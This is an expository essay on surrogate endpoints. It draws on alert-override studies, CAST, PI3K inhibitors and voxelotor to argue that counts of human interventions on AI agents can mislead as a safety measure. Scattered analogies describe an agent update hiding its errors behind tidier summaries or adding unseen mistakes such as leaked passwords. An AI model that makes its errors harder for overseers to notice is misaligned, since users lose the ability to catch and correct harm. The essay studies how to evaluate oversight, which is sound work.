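In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) reviewed 496 overrides of interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals. They judged 338 of them (68%) appropriate. The sample consisted of eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the figure may not apply to other prescribers.

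Sometimes an override is reasonable only because the prescriber plans to do something afterward, such as monitor the patient. Prescribers promised monitoring in 121 of the 338 cases, but the records showed that they did it in only 43. Across all the reasons they gave, prescribers did what they had said in 214 cases. If an override counts as appropriate only when the prescriber follows through, the share of appropriate overrides drops from 68% to 43%.

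Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys and judged only 85 of 289 overrides (29%) appropriate. The prescribers who overrode most often dismissed 95% of their alerts and the others 79%, but the share of appropriate overrides was about the same (28% and 32%). Per 1,000 alerts, the heavy overriders therefore made about 680 inappropriate overrides and the lighter ones about 540. The override count is informative here because both groups were responding to the same kind of alert and a similar share of their overrides was inappropriate, though someone had to read the records to learn that the shares were similar.

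### Did inappropriate overrides lead to harm?

Only 5 of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at whether patients were worse off after inappropriate overrides. Wong's team ran one of those five in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital between July 2016 and April 2017. The study was prospective and observational, so the researchers planned it in advance but did not change anyone's treatment. Prescribers overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts. The team used a pilot study to choose alerts that were common and could signal serious harm, then reviewed 2,448 of the overrides, from 712 hospital stays.

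Two clinical pharmacists independently judged each override against criteria for that type of alert. The criteria included factors such as whether the patient had taken the drug before and how they had reacted. If the pharmacists couldn't agree, a doctor joined them. The reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate.

The team then looked for harm in the 1,636 cases where the patient received the drug. One person summarised the patient's notes, and two reviewers who didn't know whether the override had been appropriate decided whether the drug had injured the patient. The published rates are 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and the severity of organ failure, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override (odds ratio 6.14).

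Of the 56 events, 52 were "potential", meaning that the drug could have caused them but so could something else, such as the illness that had brought the patient to intensive care. Only 4 were definite, or about 1 for every 400 overrides after which the patient received the drug. Four events are far too few to compare appropriate and inappropriate overrides.

In 36 cases, the event was not an injury but a long QT interval, a reading on a heart trace that signals a risk of dangerous heart rhythms. The team counted any corrected reading above 500 milliseconds as an adverse drug event, so much of the study's harm measure was itself a surrogate. The pharmacists also considered the patient's QT interval before treatment when judging the override. Patients who started with a long interval were presumably more likely both to have the override judged inappropriate and to exceed 500 milliseconds later,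 regardless of the drug's effect. The study did not adjust for the starting interval.

The headline rates seem to be simple averages across the five types of alert. Poly and colleagues list the rates for each type:

| Type of alert | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides | Events per 100 appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Interaction | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Dose | 17.6 | 11.1 |
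| Unsuitable for older patients | 11.1 | 0 |
| Kidney function | 30.8 | 0 |
| Plain average | 16.5 | 2.74 |

A plain average gives the 41 dose overrides as much weight as the roughly 1,800 interaction overrides. The odds ratio's published 95% interval, 4.63 to 7.71, is also too narrow for 56 events. Even if the events were split evenly between the two groups, the standard error of the log odds ratio would be at least $\sqrt{1/28+1/28}\approx 0.27$, which gives an interval of about 3.6 to 10.4. The rate was higher after inappropriate overrides for all five types of alert, so the direction is fairly believable, but the factor of six can't be assumed to hold at another hospital, let alone for AI agents.

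Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, used much the same method to study high-dose alerts in the same units. They judged 1,259 of 1,418 overrides appropriate and found 5.0 events per 100 after inappropriate overrides, compared with 1.3 after appropriate ones. The 5.0 rate comes from a single event among 20 patients' orders. If the study's 11 events were spread at random across the 811 overrides after which the patient received the drug, at least one would fall in that group of 20 about a quarter of the time, so the paper's p-value of less than 0.001 can't be right for this comparison.

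Patients received the drug after 63% of appropriate overrides but only 13% of inappropriate ones, perhaps because a pharmacist, a nurse or another doctor caught the mistake. Harm was about equally common per override in the two groups (0.8 events per 100 appropriate overrides and 0.6 per 100 inappropriate ones). Ten of the 11 events followed overrides that reviewers considered appropriate.

### Equal override rates, unequal harm

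Suppose two hospitals each get 1,000 alerts and override 900 of them. Patients have 12 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2 per 100 appropriate ones, close to the rates for interaction alerts in the intensive care study. For simplicity, every patient receives the drug.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of overrides that are appropriate | 90% | 30% |
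| Events after inappropriate overrides | 90 × 0.12 = 10.8 | 630 × 0.12 = 75.6 |
| Events after appropriate overrides | 810 × 0.02 = 16.2 | 270 × 0.02 = 5.4 |
| Total expected events | 27 | 81 |

Hospital B has the same override rate as Hospital A but three times as many events, and seven times as many after inappropriate overrides. Both shares are within, or a few percentage points outside, the range that reviewers have found for kidney alerts.

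Hospital A could also lower its override rate without helping anyone. If it switched off 500 alerts that doctors were rightly overriding, it would have 400 overrides out of 500 alerts. The override rate would fall from 90% to 80% and the number of overrides would fall by more than half, but the expected number of events would stay at 27. Doctors might then pay more attention to the remaining alerts, which would be a benefit, but the lower count wouldn't show whether they did.

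### How to review a sample

A team that runs AI agents can use the same method on its own interventions, or on flagged actions that users allowed. It needs a random sample from each type of event, because a purely random sample might contain hardly any of the rare types. It then has to weight the results back to the whole. If $N_k$ is the number of overrides of type $k$ and $a_k$ is the share of the sample of that type that reviewers judged appropriate, the overall share is

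$$a = \frac{\sum_k N_k a_k}{\sum_k N_k}$$

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) shows why results should be weighted by alert type. Doctors at two Saudi hospitals overrode 4.2 million alerts, about 80% of which concerned duplicate drugs. The researchers reviewed 307 overrides, about 37 from each of the main types, and judged 79.5% appropriate. Weighting the results by the number of overrides of each type raises that figure to about 86.5%, which lowers the estimated number of inappropriate overrides by roughly 300,000. The weighted figure depends heavily on the 37 duplicate-drug overrides, of which 5 were inappropriate. The 95% interval for the inappropriate share of duplicate-drug overrides runs from about 6% to 28%, so the team would have done better to review more of them.

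Reviewers should write their criteria before they judge the sample. Cho and colleagues had six clinicians draft criteria, test them on 50 random overrides and revise them until the clinicians agreed on more than 90% of the overrides. For a coding agent, a criterion might be that allowing a flagged deletion is appropriate if the user asked for the deletion and a recent backup existed.

Two people should then judge each case independently, without knowing how it turned out, because people who know that a patient was injured tend to judge the decision more harshly. Wong's team hid the appropriateness judgements from the reviewers who looked for harm, but doesn't describe hiding the outcomes from the pharmacists who judged the overrides. Outcomes are easy to hide when the case involves an agent, since someone can cut the log at the moment the user decided and give the rest to a separate pair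 of reviewers to check for harm. The sample also has to be small enough that the reviewers don't tire.

The team should report how often the reviewers agreed before they discussed their differences. Raw agreement can flatter them, because two people who each call most overrides appropriate will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In the intensive care study of five alert types, the pharmacists agreed on 92.1% of cases. If each called about 81.6% of overrides appropriate, chance agreement would be $0.816^2 + 0.184^2 \approx 0.70$, and kappa would be about 0.74. The published kappa is 0.89, perhaps because the pharmacists chose among more than two categories. Publishing the full table of both reviewers' answers would let readers calculate kappa themselves.

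### What case review can't settle

All these studies of harm are observational, so the patients whose doctors overrode alerts inappropriately may have differed from the others in ways that affected their health. In the intensive care study, inappropriate overrides were associated with a stay 2.25 days longer. The overrides are unlikely to have caused all of that increase, because so few led to an adverse event. Very sick patients stay longer and need riskier drugs, and adjusting for organ failure accounts for only part of the difference in how sick patients were.

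Sicker patients can have more overrides even if doctors take more care with them. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, studied an emergency department in Seoul. Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. But the sickest patients set off more alerts, so they had about 0.8 overrides per visit, compared with 0.4 for the least ill. Comparing overrides per patient would therefore make them look more dangerous than comparing them per alert.

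Case review also doesn't show what would have happened if the doctor had accepted the alert. The patient might have avoided a side effect, or might have got worse without the drug. Reviewers can judge whether the override was reasonable given what the doctor knew, but that doesn't establish whether it prevented or caused harm.

Finally, reviews of overrides miss dangerous orders that set off no alert. If a hospital switched off its most useful warnings, it could injure more patients even as reviewers found a higher share of the remaining overrides appropriate.

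## Medical surrogates that misled regulators

Regulators have approved drugs because they improved a surrogate, and later trials have sometimes shown that those drugs harmed patients. The best-known examples are the heart-rhythm drugs encainide and flecainide. More recent examples are a class of blood-cancer drugs and a drug for sickle cell disease, though the evidence against them is less complete. Each drug changed the surrogate much as its makers had hoped, so collecting more data on the surrogate would not have revealed the problem.

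### Heart-rhythm drugs

Some people who survive a heart attack later have many ventricular premature beats, which are extra heartbeats out of step with the normal rhythm. By the 1980s, a large body of research had shown that these patients had an unusually high risk of sudden death from an electrical disturbance of the heart. NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) describes how doctors reasoned that encainide and flecainide, which suppress the extra beats, should therefore save lives. They wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions for the drugs.

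According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved flecainide in 1985 for a narrower use, sustained ventricular tachycardia, which is a fast and dangerous heart rhythm. Doctors also gave the drug to heart attack survivors because their extra beats were a warning sign, and this practice spread because they trusted the surrogate. The surrogate therefore misled doctors more than it misled the regulator. Safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in patients with heart disease.

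Many doctors thought a placebo trial would be unethical because they were sure the drugs worked. The sceptics prevailed, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 with more than 2,000 heart attack survivors. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient, so they knew which patients had fewer extra beats on a drug. They then randomly assigned only those patients, for whom the drugs improved the surrogate, to stay on a drug or take a placebo.

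In August 1989 the investigators announced that patients on encainide or flecainide were more than twice as likely to die as those on placebo. In the trial's full report in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died after about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), or roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A second trial, of the related drug moricizine, also ended early because more patients on the drug died or had cardiac arrests.

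The drugs slow the heart's electrical signal, which can be dangerous where a heart attack has left scars or a poor blood supply. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the extra deaths to those two conditions. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* adds that rhythm disturbances and episodes of poor blood supply were about equally common with and without the drugs, but were more often fatal in patients taking them. Counting these episodes without recording which were fatal would therefore also have missed the harm.

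*Reappraising Use of Flecainide* argues that doctors have since drawn too broad a lesson from CAST. Only 38% of the trial's patients had undergone surgery or a catheter procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Guidelines later advised against flecainide and similar drugs in many other heart conditions without relevant data. Even if that criticism is right, suppressing extra heartbeats was a bad surrogate in the patients for whom doctors mainly used it.

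An AI agent could fail in a similar way if an update made its errors harder to notice, for example by giving users tidier summaries of its work. Users would interrupt the agent less often, and more errors would get through. The analogy is imperfect because interruptions, unlike extra heartbeats, can prevent harm.

### PI3K inhibitors for blood cancers

PI3K inhibitors block an enzyme that helps cancerous white blood cells grow and survive. Between 2014 and 2021 the FDA approved four of them (idelalisib, copanlisib, duvelisib and umbralisib) for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, slow-growing lymphomas, or both. Many patients with these cancers live for years and go through several treatments, so trials that measure deaths take a long time.

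The FDA therefore accepted two surrogates, response rate (the share of patients whose cancer shrinks by a set amount) and progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies). There were good reasons to believe in both. The enzyme is often overactive in these cancers, and in follicular lymphoma, the most common slow-growing type, patients whose cancer grows within two years of diagnosis or first treatment tend to have the worst survival. This link between early growth and survival is an individual-level association, like the one between extra heartbeats and sudden death.

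For relapsed lymphomas, the FDA used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and usually requires follow-up trials. The evidence came from single-arm trials, in which every patient takes the drug. In follicular lymphoma, 54% of patients responded to idelalisib, 59% to copanlisib, 42% to duvelisib and 43% to umbralisib. For relapsed leukaemia, the FDA had randomised trials. In the trial that supported idelalisib's approval, adding the drug to rituximab, a standard antibody treatment, raised median progression-free survival from 6.5 to 19.4 months.

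A single-arm trial can't show whether a drug shortens lives, because some patients would have died of their cancer anyway. Gormley (2022), in *FDA Introductory Comments*, lists this among the reasons the harm from PI3K inhibitors was hard to see, and presents the randomised trials that later caused concern. FDA's *Phosphatidylinositol 3-Kinase (PI3K) Inhibitors in Hematologic Malignancies* (2022) gives most of the progression results from the same trials. A hazard ratio below 1 means events happened at a lower rate with the PI3K inhibitor, and a ratio above 1 means a higher rate.

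| Trial, drug and cancer | Hazard ratio for progression or death | Deaths with the drug | Deaths in the control group | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0123: idelalisib, untreated leukaemia | 1.10 | 12 of 157 | 4 of 154 | 3.34 (1.08–10.39) |
| 0124: idelalisib, treated lymphoma | 0.50 | 10 of 191 | 1 of 95 | 4.74 (0.6–37.12) |
| 0125: idelalisib, treated lymphoma | 0.74 | 27 of 320 | 9 of 155 | 1.51 (0.71–3.23) |
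| DUO: duvelisib, treated leukaemia | Significantly better with the drug | 80 of 160 | 70 of 159 | 1.09 (0.79–1.51) |
| CHRONOS-3: copanlisib, treated lymphoma | 0.52 | 56 of 307 | 32 of 151 | 0.87 (0.57–1.35) |
| UNITY-CLL: umbralisib, treated and untreated leukaemia | 0.55 | Not given | Not given | 1.23 (includes 1) |

Most of these results are weak individually. Only the first interval excludes 1, and the FDA's significance test for that trial gave a p-value of 0.055. CHRONOS-3 has a ratio below 1 but is listed because patients on copanlisib had worse survival for about the first two years, before the curves crossed. The FDA was more worried that the pattern recurred across trials, which it called unprecedented in oncology.

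In the companies' earlier data, the drugs had sometimes appeared to lower the risk of death. When the FDA approved duvelisib for leukaemia patients who had already had at least two treatments, the hazard ratio for death in that group was 0.82, but it had risen to 1.06 by the final analysis.

In 2016, the three idelalisib trials ended early because of the deaths. In the combined results, 7.3% of patients on idelalisib died (49 of 668), compared with 3.5% of control patients (14 of 404). Adverse events such as infections accounted for 40 of the 49 deaths with idelalisib and 8 of the 14 without it. Deaths from other causes were about equally common in the two groups (1.3% and 1.5%). Combining the trials ignores the differences between them, but the totals support the FDA's view that side effects, not a failure to control the cancer, caused most of the extra deaths.

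Progression-free survival can also hide deaths, because it counts death and cancer growth equally. In trial 0123, there were 11 events with idelalisib and 12 without, and the hazard ratio of 1.10 made the two groups look almost equal. But all 11 events with idelalisib were deaths, whereas 10 of the 12 without it were cancer growth.

In other patients, the surrogate seems to have correctly indicated a survival benefit. In the trial behind idelalisib's leukaemia approval, 17 of 110 patients on the drug died, compared with 40 of 110 in the control group. Another trial gave 416 patients with previously treated leukaemia the same background drugs as trial 0123, with or without idelalisib. Its hazard ratio for death was 0.62 (0.42 to 0.92), compared with 3.34 in previously untreated patients. The FDA treats these survival results as exploratory because neither trial had an adequate plan for testing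 survival. But the difference between the ratios is large and has a plausible explanation. Patients with advanced disease have more to gain from controlling the cancer, and Gormley notes that patients with less previous treatment may be more prone to the drugs' immune side effects.

The doses were probably too high as well. Companies had mostly looked for the highest dose patients could tolerate, or one close to it. Higher doses caused more side effects but generally didn't clearly improve response, and some patients had responded to idelalisib at two thirds of the approved dose. A company that judges a dose by the response rate alone has little reason to try a lower one.

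#### The vote and the objections

On 21 April 2022 the FDA's cancer-drug advisers voted 16 to 0, with one abstention, that randomised data should support future approvals of PI3K inhibitors, according to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022). The member who abstained wanted randomised trials if early studies raised concerns, but was not comfortable requiring them for every drug in the class. Some members worried that a stricter standard would delay new treatments.

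By then, companies had given up the lymphoma approvals for three of the four drugs, though not always because of deaths. The maker of idelalisib couldn't recruit enough patients for its follow-up trial, and the maker of duvelisib never started one. The maker of umbralisib gave up its approval after updated survival figures from UNITY-CLL moved further in favour of the control group.

*Letter from the Editor* (Furman, 2022) argues that the FDA was wrong about umbralisib. Patients in UNITY-CLL took umbralisib until their cancer progressed, whereas the control treatment had a fixed length. Because umbralisib delayed progression, patients stayed on it longer and had more time to suffer side effects. COVID-19 arrived after most control patients had finished treatment, while many umbralisib patients were still being treated. Without the COVID-19 deaths, the hazard ratio falls from 1.23 to 1.03.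 Furman also points out that 1.23 was not statistically significant, and that the trial behind an approved combination that includes venetoclax, another leukaemia drug, had a ratio of 1.24.

The point about COVID-19 is good, but it can't explain the idelalisib trials, which ended in 2016. Excluding the COVID-19 deaths entirely may also go too far, because a drug that weakens the immune system could have contributed to them. The lack of statistical significance doesn't show that umbralisib was safe, since a trial with few deaths can easily miss a real increase.

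Committee members also raised the length of treatment. According to FDA's *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC) Meeting* (2022), agency staff agreed that treating patients until progression undoubtedly added to the toxicity. But liver damage typically appeared within two or three months and severe diarrhoea or colitis within three to six, so long treatment was probably not the whole explanation. A patient who stays on a drug because it is working, and then dies of its toxicity, has still died from the treatment. Furman agrees that these drugs are more toxic and less effective than the main alternatives, and wants to keep them for patients who have run out of other options.

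An agent update could mislead in the same way if it prevented the mistakes users usually interrupt but added a rarer kind they can't see, such as leaking passwords. This harm would be harder to measure than deaths in a medical trial, because investigators can count deaths fairly reliably, while a leaked password may never be discovered.

### Voxelotor for sickle cell disease

People with sickle cell disease inherit an abnormal form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. After releasing its oxygen, the abnormal haemoglobin can form long chains that bend the cells into a sickle shape. These cells break up early, causing anaemia, and block small blood vessels, causing attacks of severe pain called pain crises.

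Voxelotor binds to haemoglobin and stabilises it in its oxygen-carrying form, which keeps the chains from forming. The surrogate, the level of haemoglobin in the blood, was easy to believe in because anaemia is a direct result of the disease and the drug acts on the first step that leads to it. The approach also had a precedent in hydroxyurea, the standard treatment. *Drug development for sickle cell disease* (Cançado and Costa, 2026) reports that hydroxyurea also reduces the formation of chains, and that patients who take it have fewer pain crises and live longer.

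The main trial randomly assigned 274 patients to a higher dose of voxelotor, a lower dose or a placebo. *A contemporary review of the management strategies for sickle cell disease* (Emmanuel, Moussa and colleagues, 2024) reports that after 24 weeks, haemoglobin had risen by more than 1 gram per decilitre in 51% of patients on the higher dose and 7% on placebo, and that fewer red cells were breaking up. The FDA approved the drug in 2019.

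Pfizer withdrew voxelotor worldwide in September 2024 and stopped all trials of the drug because newer data suggested that the risks outweighed the benefits. Cançado and Costa describe two of the trials. In one, which enrolled 236 children at high risk of stroke, 8 died on voxelotor and 2 on placebo. In the other, for leg ulcers, 8 of 88 patients died during a phase in which everyone took the drug. Studies had also indicated that patients on voxelotor had more pain crises.

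It is still unclear why these patients died, or how many of the deaths voxelotor caused. If the drug had no effect and the two groups of children were the same size, ten deaths would split at least this unevenly against voxelotor about 5% of the time. The leg-ulcer deaths are even harder to interpret, because that phase had no control group. Diamantidis, Argyrakouli and colleagues (2026) write in *Anemia in a Cohort of Greek Patients with Sickle Cell Disease* that the withdrawal followed many deaths at sites where malaria is common. Malaria may have killed patients regardless of the drug, although that alone wouldn't explain a difference between randomised groups. The drug may also have made infections more dangerous, which would be a harm even if it appeared only in some countries.

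Another possibility is that the extra haemoglobin was less useful than it looked. If voxelotor makes haemoglobin hold on to its oxygen, a patient can have more haemoglobin without delivering much more oxygen to the body. More red cells can also thicken the blood. Emmanuel and colleagues describe a related problem with exchange transfusions, which replace a patient's blood. Earlier studies that let haemoglobin rise above 10 grams per decilitre reported serious neurological complications, but none occurred among ten patients whose doctors aimed for about 10. This shows that a higher haemoglobin level isn't always better for these patients, though it doesn't show what went wrong with voxelotor.

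Measuring pain crises directly would have been better but would not have removed all doubt. Crizanlizumab, another sickle cell drug, cut crises by 45% in a trial of 198 patients, and regulators gave it conditional approval. A later trial found no significant difference from placebo. The definition of a pain crisis also varies between trials, much as the definition of an intervention varies between agent developers.

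If local risks such as malaria turn out to matter, the closest parallel for an AI agent would be a release that reduces interventions by office staff with good backups and is then given to people without backups. The analogy is loose, partly because engineers can often find out what went wrong by replaying a session in a copy of the system, while nobody can replay a patient's treatment.

### Four ways for a surrogate to fail

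*Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes four ways a surrogate can fail. The agent examples in the last column are analogies.

| What goes wrong | Medical example | Example for an intervention count |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate is a sign of the disease but doesn't cause the outcome | Extra heartbeats may largely have been a sign of a damaged heart | Vague instructions cause both interruptions and harm. A faster agent annoys users less but still misreads the instructions |
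| The disease does damage by several routes, and the drug affects only the one that runs through the surrogate | Voxelotor raises haemoglobin, but inflammation and sticky blood cells also contribute to pain crises | An update stops the agent from deleting files, which users interrupt, but not from writing insecure code, which they accept |
| The drug changes the outcome by a route that the surrogate misses | Interferon gamma prevented infections in an inherited immune disorder without restoring the cell function that researchers had expected it to improve | Better backups reduce harm, but users interrupt just as often |
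| The drug has other effects, unrelated to the disease process | PI3K inhibitors caused fatal infections | An update adds a new kind of mistake that users can't see |

These failures have different consequences. If the surrogate is only a sign of the disease, or reflects only one of several routes, a drug may do less good than expected, but that alone doesn't make it dangerous. If the surrogate misses a route by which the drug helps, researchers may reject a useful drug. The deaths in CAST required the fourth kind of failure, because the drugs had a lethal effect of their own. Extra beats may also have been a poor target, which is the first kind of failure, but that alone would only have made the drugs useless.

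The diabetes drug rosiglitazone may be another example of the fourth kind. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* describes how American and European regulators approved it in 1999 and 2000 because it lowered blood sugar. A trial that followed 4,447 patients for six years found no improvement in cardiovascular risk, and more patients on the drug went into hospital with heart failure.

### The surrogate paradox

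The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, but the treatment makes outcomes worse. An invented trial with 1,000 heart patients in each group shows how all three can be true at once.

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with many extra beats | 500, of whom 10% die | 100, of whom 15% die |
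| Patients with few extra beats | 500, of whom 4% die | 900, of whom 9% die |
| Total deaths | 50 + 20 = 70 | 15 + 81 = 96 |

The drug cuts the number of patients with many extra beats from 500 to 100. In both groups, patients with fewer beats are less likely to die. But the drug also adds five percentage points to everyone's risk of death, so deaths rise from 70 to 96. If the drug had suppressed the beats without adding that risk, and the beats caused deaths, 46 patients would have died.

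Only a comparison with untreated patients shows the extra deaths. Among treated patients, those with fewer extra beats did better, so someone who looked only at them might conclude that the drug was working. A bigger sample would only make that association more precise. Statisticians have worked out conditions that rule out the paradox, but a strong correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is not enough to rule it out.

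CAST is a clear real case of a surrogate that misled regulators. Trial 0124 of idelalisib may be another, since the drug halved the rate of progression or death but more patients died on it than in the control group. However, 11 deaths are too few to be sure. Voxelotor may also be a case, if it caused the deaths among patients who took it.

Surrogates can also mislead more mildly, by making a useful drug look better than it is. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* cites an analysis in which trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overstated treatment benefits by more than 40% on average. That average can't be used to correct the result for any one drug, and no percentage adjustment would have corrected the surrogate in CAST, which pointed in the wrong direction.

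### Why blood pressure held up

Blood pressure has worked well as a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues cite a trial that justified its use with a meta-analysis of 123 trials and 613,815 participants. The meta-analysis found a trial-level association, meaning that trials with larger reductions in systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) also had larger reductions in strokes, heart failure, major cardiovascular disease and deaths.

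There are also good medical reasons to trust blood pressure as a surrogate. High pressure damages blood vessels and strains the heart, so lowering it acts on a cause of strokes, not just a sign of them. Drugs that lower it by different means have prevented strokes and heart attacks, which makes it less likely that the benefit comes from an unrelated effect of one drug. But types of drug differ in how well they protect against particular diseases. A new drug could also have a dangerous side effect that a blood-pressure reading would miss, so safety monitoring is still necessary despite the surrogate's good record.

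Manyara and colleagues also quote trials with a much weaker justification for their surrogate. The researchers had agreed with the FDA to use a fall of at least 30% in parathyroid hormone, which helps control calcium in the blood, as their main outcome. They acknowledged that no published data specifically documented a clinical benefit from such a fall. Their evidence was that patients with very high levels had more deaths, fractures and cardiovascular events than patients with lower levels. Doctors had the same kind of evidence about extra heartbeats before CAST. The hormone may still be a good surrogate, but this association can't establish that.

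Such gaps are common. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (Wallach et al., 2024) examined 37 surrogates for 32 chronic diseases other than cancer, taken from a list that the FDA publishes for companies planning trials. The study searched for meta-analyses of clinical trials that measured how strongly a treatment's effect on the surrogate was associated with its effect on any clinical outcome, and found none for 22 of the 37 surrogates (59%). *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints* (Jordan, 2024) reports that few of the other 15 had strong evidence of an association.

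The lack of a meta-analysis doesn't show that those 22 surrogates are bad. For some diseases there may be too few trials to combine, and the FDA may have seen unpublished evidence. *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* explains that the list deliberately mixes validated surrogates, which are backed by strong clinical data, with ones that are only reasonably likely to predict a benefit. A company or doctor could easily mistake the second kind for validated surrogates. Wallach therefore recommends that the FDA add a summary of the evidence for each surrogate, or state that no studies are available.

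## Testing the count within one deployment

The heart-rhythm drugs looked safe until CAST compared deaths between treated and untreated patients. A company can run the same kind of comparison on an agent by randomly assigning each session to the old or new release, then recording whether anyone intervened and whether harm occurred. With random assignment, the users and tasks in the two groups of sessions, called arms, differ only by chance.

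Suppose a company does this with 10,000 sessions in each arm:

| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an intervention | 1,000 | 500 |
| Harms in those sessions | 20 (2%) | 10 (2%) |
| Sessions without an intervention | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Harms in those sessions | 18 (0.2%) | 38 (0.4%) |
| Total harms | 38 | 48 |

Interventions halve under the new release, but harm rises by about a quarter. Harm is ten times as common in sessions with an intervention as in those without under the old release, and five times as common under the new one. As in the invented heart-drug trial, the link within each arm is misleading, because it suggests that a release with fewer interventions will also have less harm.

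### The Prentice criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. Testing whether two treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint. Let $Z$ be the release, $S$ be 1 if somebody intervened in the session and 0 otherwise, and $Y$ be 1 if harm occurred and 0 otherwise. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, list the four criteria that statisticians use to check the definition, which for an agent become:

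| Criterion | In words | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| $P(S \mid Z) \neq P(S)$ | The release affects how often people intervene | Holds: 10% and 5% |
| $P(Y \mid Z) \neq P(Y)$ | The release affects how often harm occurs | Unclear: 0.38% and 0.48%, which could be chance |
| $P(Y \mid S) \neq P(Y)$ | Harm is more or less common in sessions with an intervention | Holds: 2%, against 0.2% or 0.4% |
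| $P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S)$ | Once we know whether anyone intervened, the release makes no difference to harm | Fails: 0.2% and 0.4% in sessions without an intervention |

The fourth criterion is the central one. If it holds, the harm rate depends on the release only through the share of sessions with an intervention:

$$P(Y=1 \mid Z) = P(Y=1 \mid S=0) + \bigl[P(Y=1 \mid S=1) - P(Y=1 \mid S=0)\bigr]\,P(S=1 \mid Z)$$

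At the old release's rates, the harm rate is 0.2% plus 1.8% times the share of sessions with an intervention. A 10% share gives a harm rate of 0.38%. The new release's 5% share gives 0.29%, so it should have caused 29 harms in 10,000 sessions. It caused 48 because the harm rate doubled in sessions where nobody intervened.

The formula works because a session either has an intervention or doesn't. Molenberghs et al. (2002) note that Prentice's criteria are equivalent to his definition only when the endpoints are binary. Suppose a team instead distinguishes three outcomes: no intervention (0.2% harm), a correction (1%) and an emergency stop (1.8%). If a release moves 100 sessions from correction to no intervention and another 100 from correction to emergency stop, the pattern of interventions changes, but the expected harm stays the same.

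Whether a surrogate meets the definition also depends on which treatments are being compared. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs. Similarly, an intervention count that passes the test for a new model may fail it for a redesigned approval screen, because the screen affects what users notice.

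Prentice's main example shows how hard it is to choose a surrogate that meets the fourth criterion. Researchers wanted to evaluate breast cancer screening by counting advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" had to be broad enough that women outside it had very little risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrow enough that women inside it had the same risk whether or not they had been screened.

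A team that counts interventions has the same difficulty. If it counts only emergency stops, it will put many dangerous sessions in the group without an intervention. If it counts every correction, it will group near-disasters with complaints about formatting, and a release can easily change the proportion of each.

The fourth criterion can fail even when the count is right. In the earlier invented example, release C makes half as many harmful attempts as release A, and users stop 80% of them under both. If each session has at most one attempt or intervention, and a stop always prevents the harm, A has 48 interventions and 2 harms per 1,000 sessions, and C has 24 interventions and 1 harm. The criterion fails because harm in sessions without an intervention falls from 0.21% under A to 0.10% under C, even though the count and the harm both halve.

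This happens because missed failures are, by definition, in sessions where nobody stopped the agent. Those sessions become safer if the agent makes fewer dangerous mistakes and more dangerous if users pay less attention. The fourth criterion requires the harm rate in those sessions to stay the same, so most releases that matter for safety will probably violate it. A violation shows only that the count doesn't contain enough information to predict harm, and the team still has to find out whether harm rose or fell.

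### The proportion of the effect explained

Few surrogates capture a treatment's whole effect, so Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed estimating the share they capture in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases* (1992). They used a trial in which 3,806 men with high cholesterol took either cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, or a placebo. Of the men on the drug, 6.9% had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 8.8% of those on placebo. The drug's effect on the log odds of these events was −0.261. Adjusting for the men's cholesterol levels at one year reduced it to −0.131, so cholesterol explained about half the effect.

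The same idea can be applied to the agent experiment, using differences in the number of harms. If the fall in interventions had been the only change, harms would have gone from 38 to 29, a change of −9. The actual change was +10, so the proportion explained is

$$\frac{29-38}{48-38} = \frac{-9}{+10} = -0.9$$

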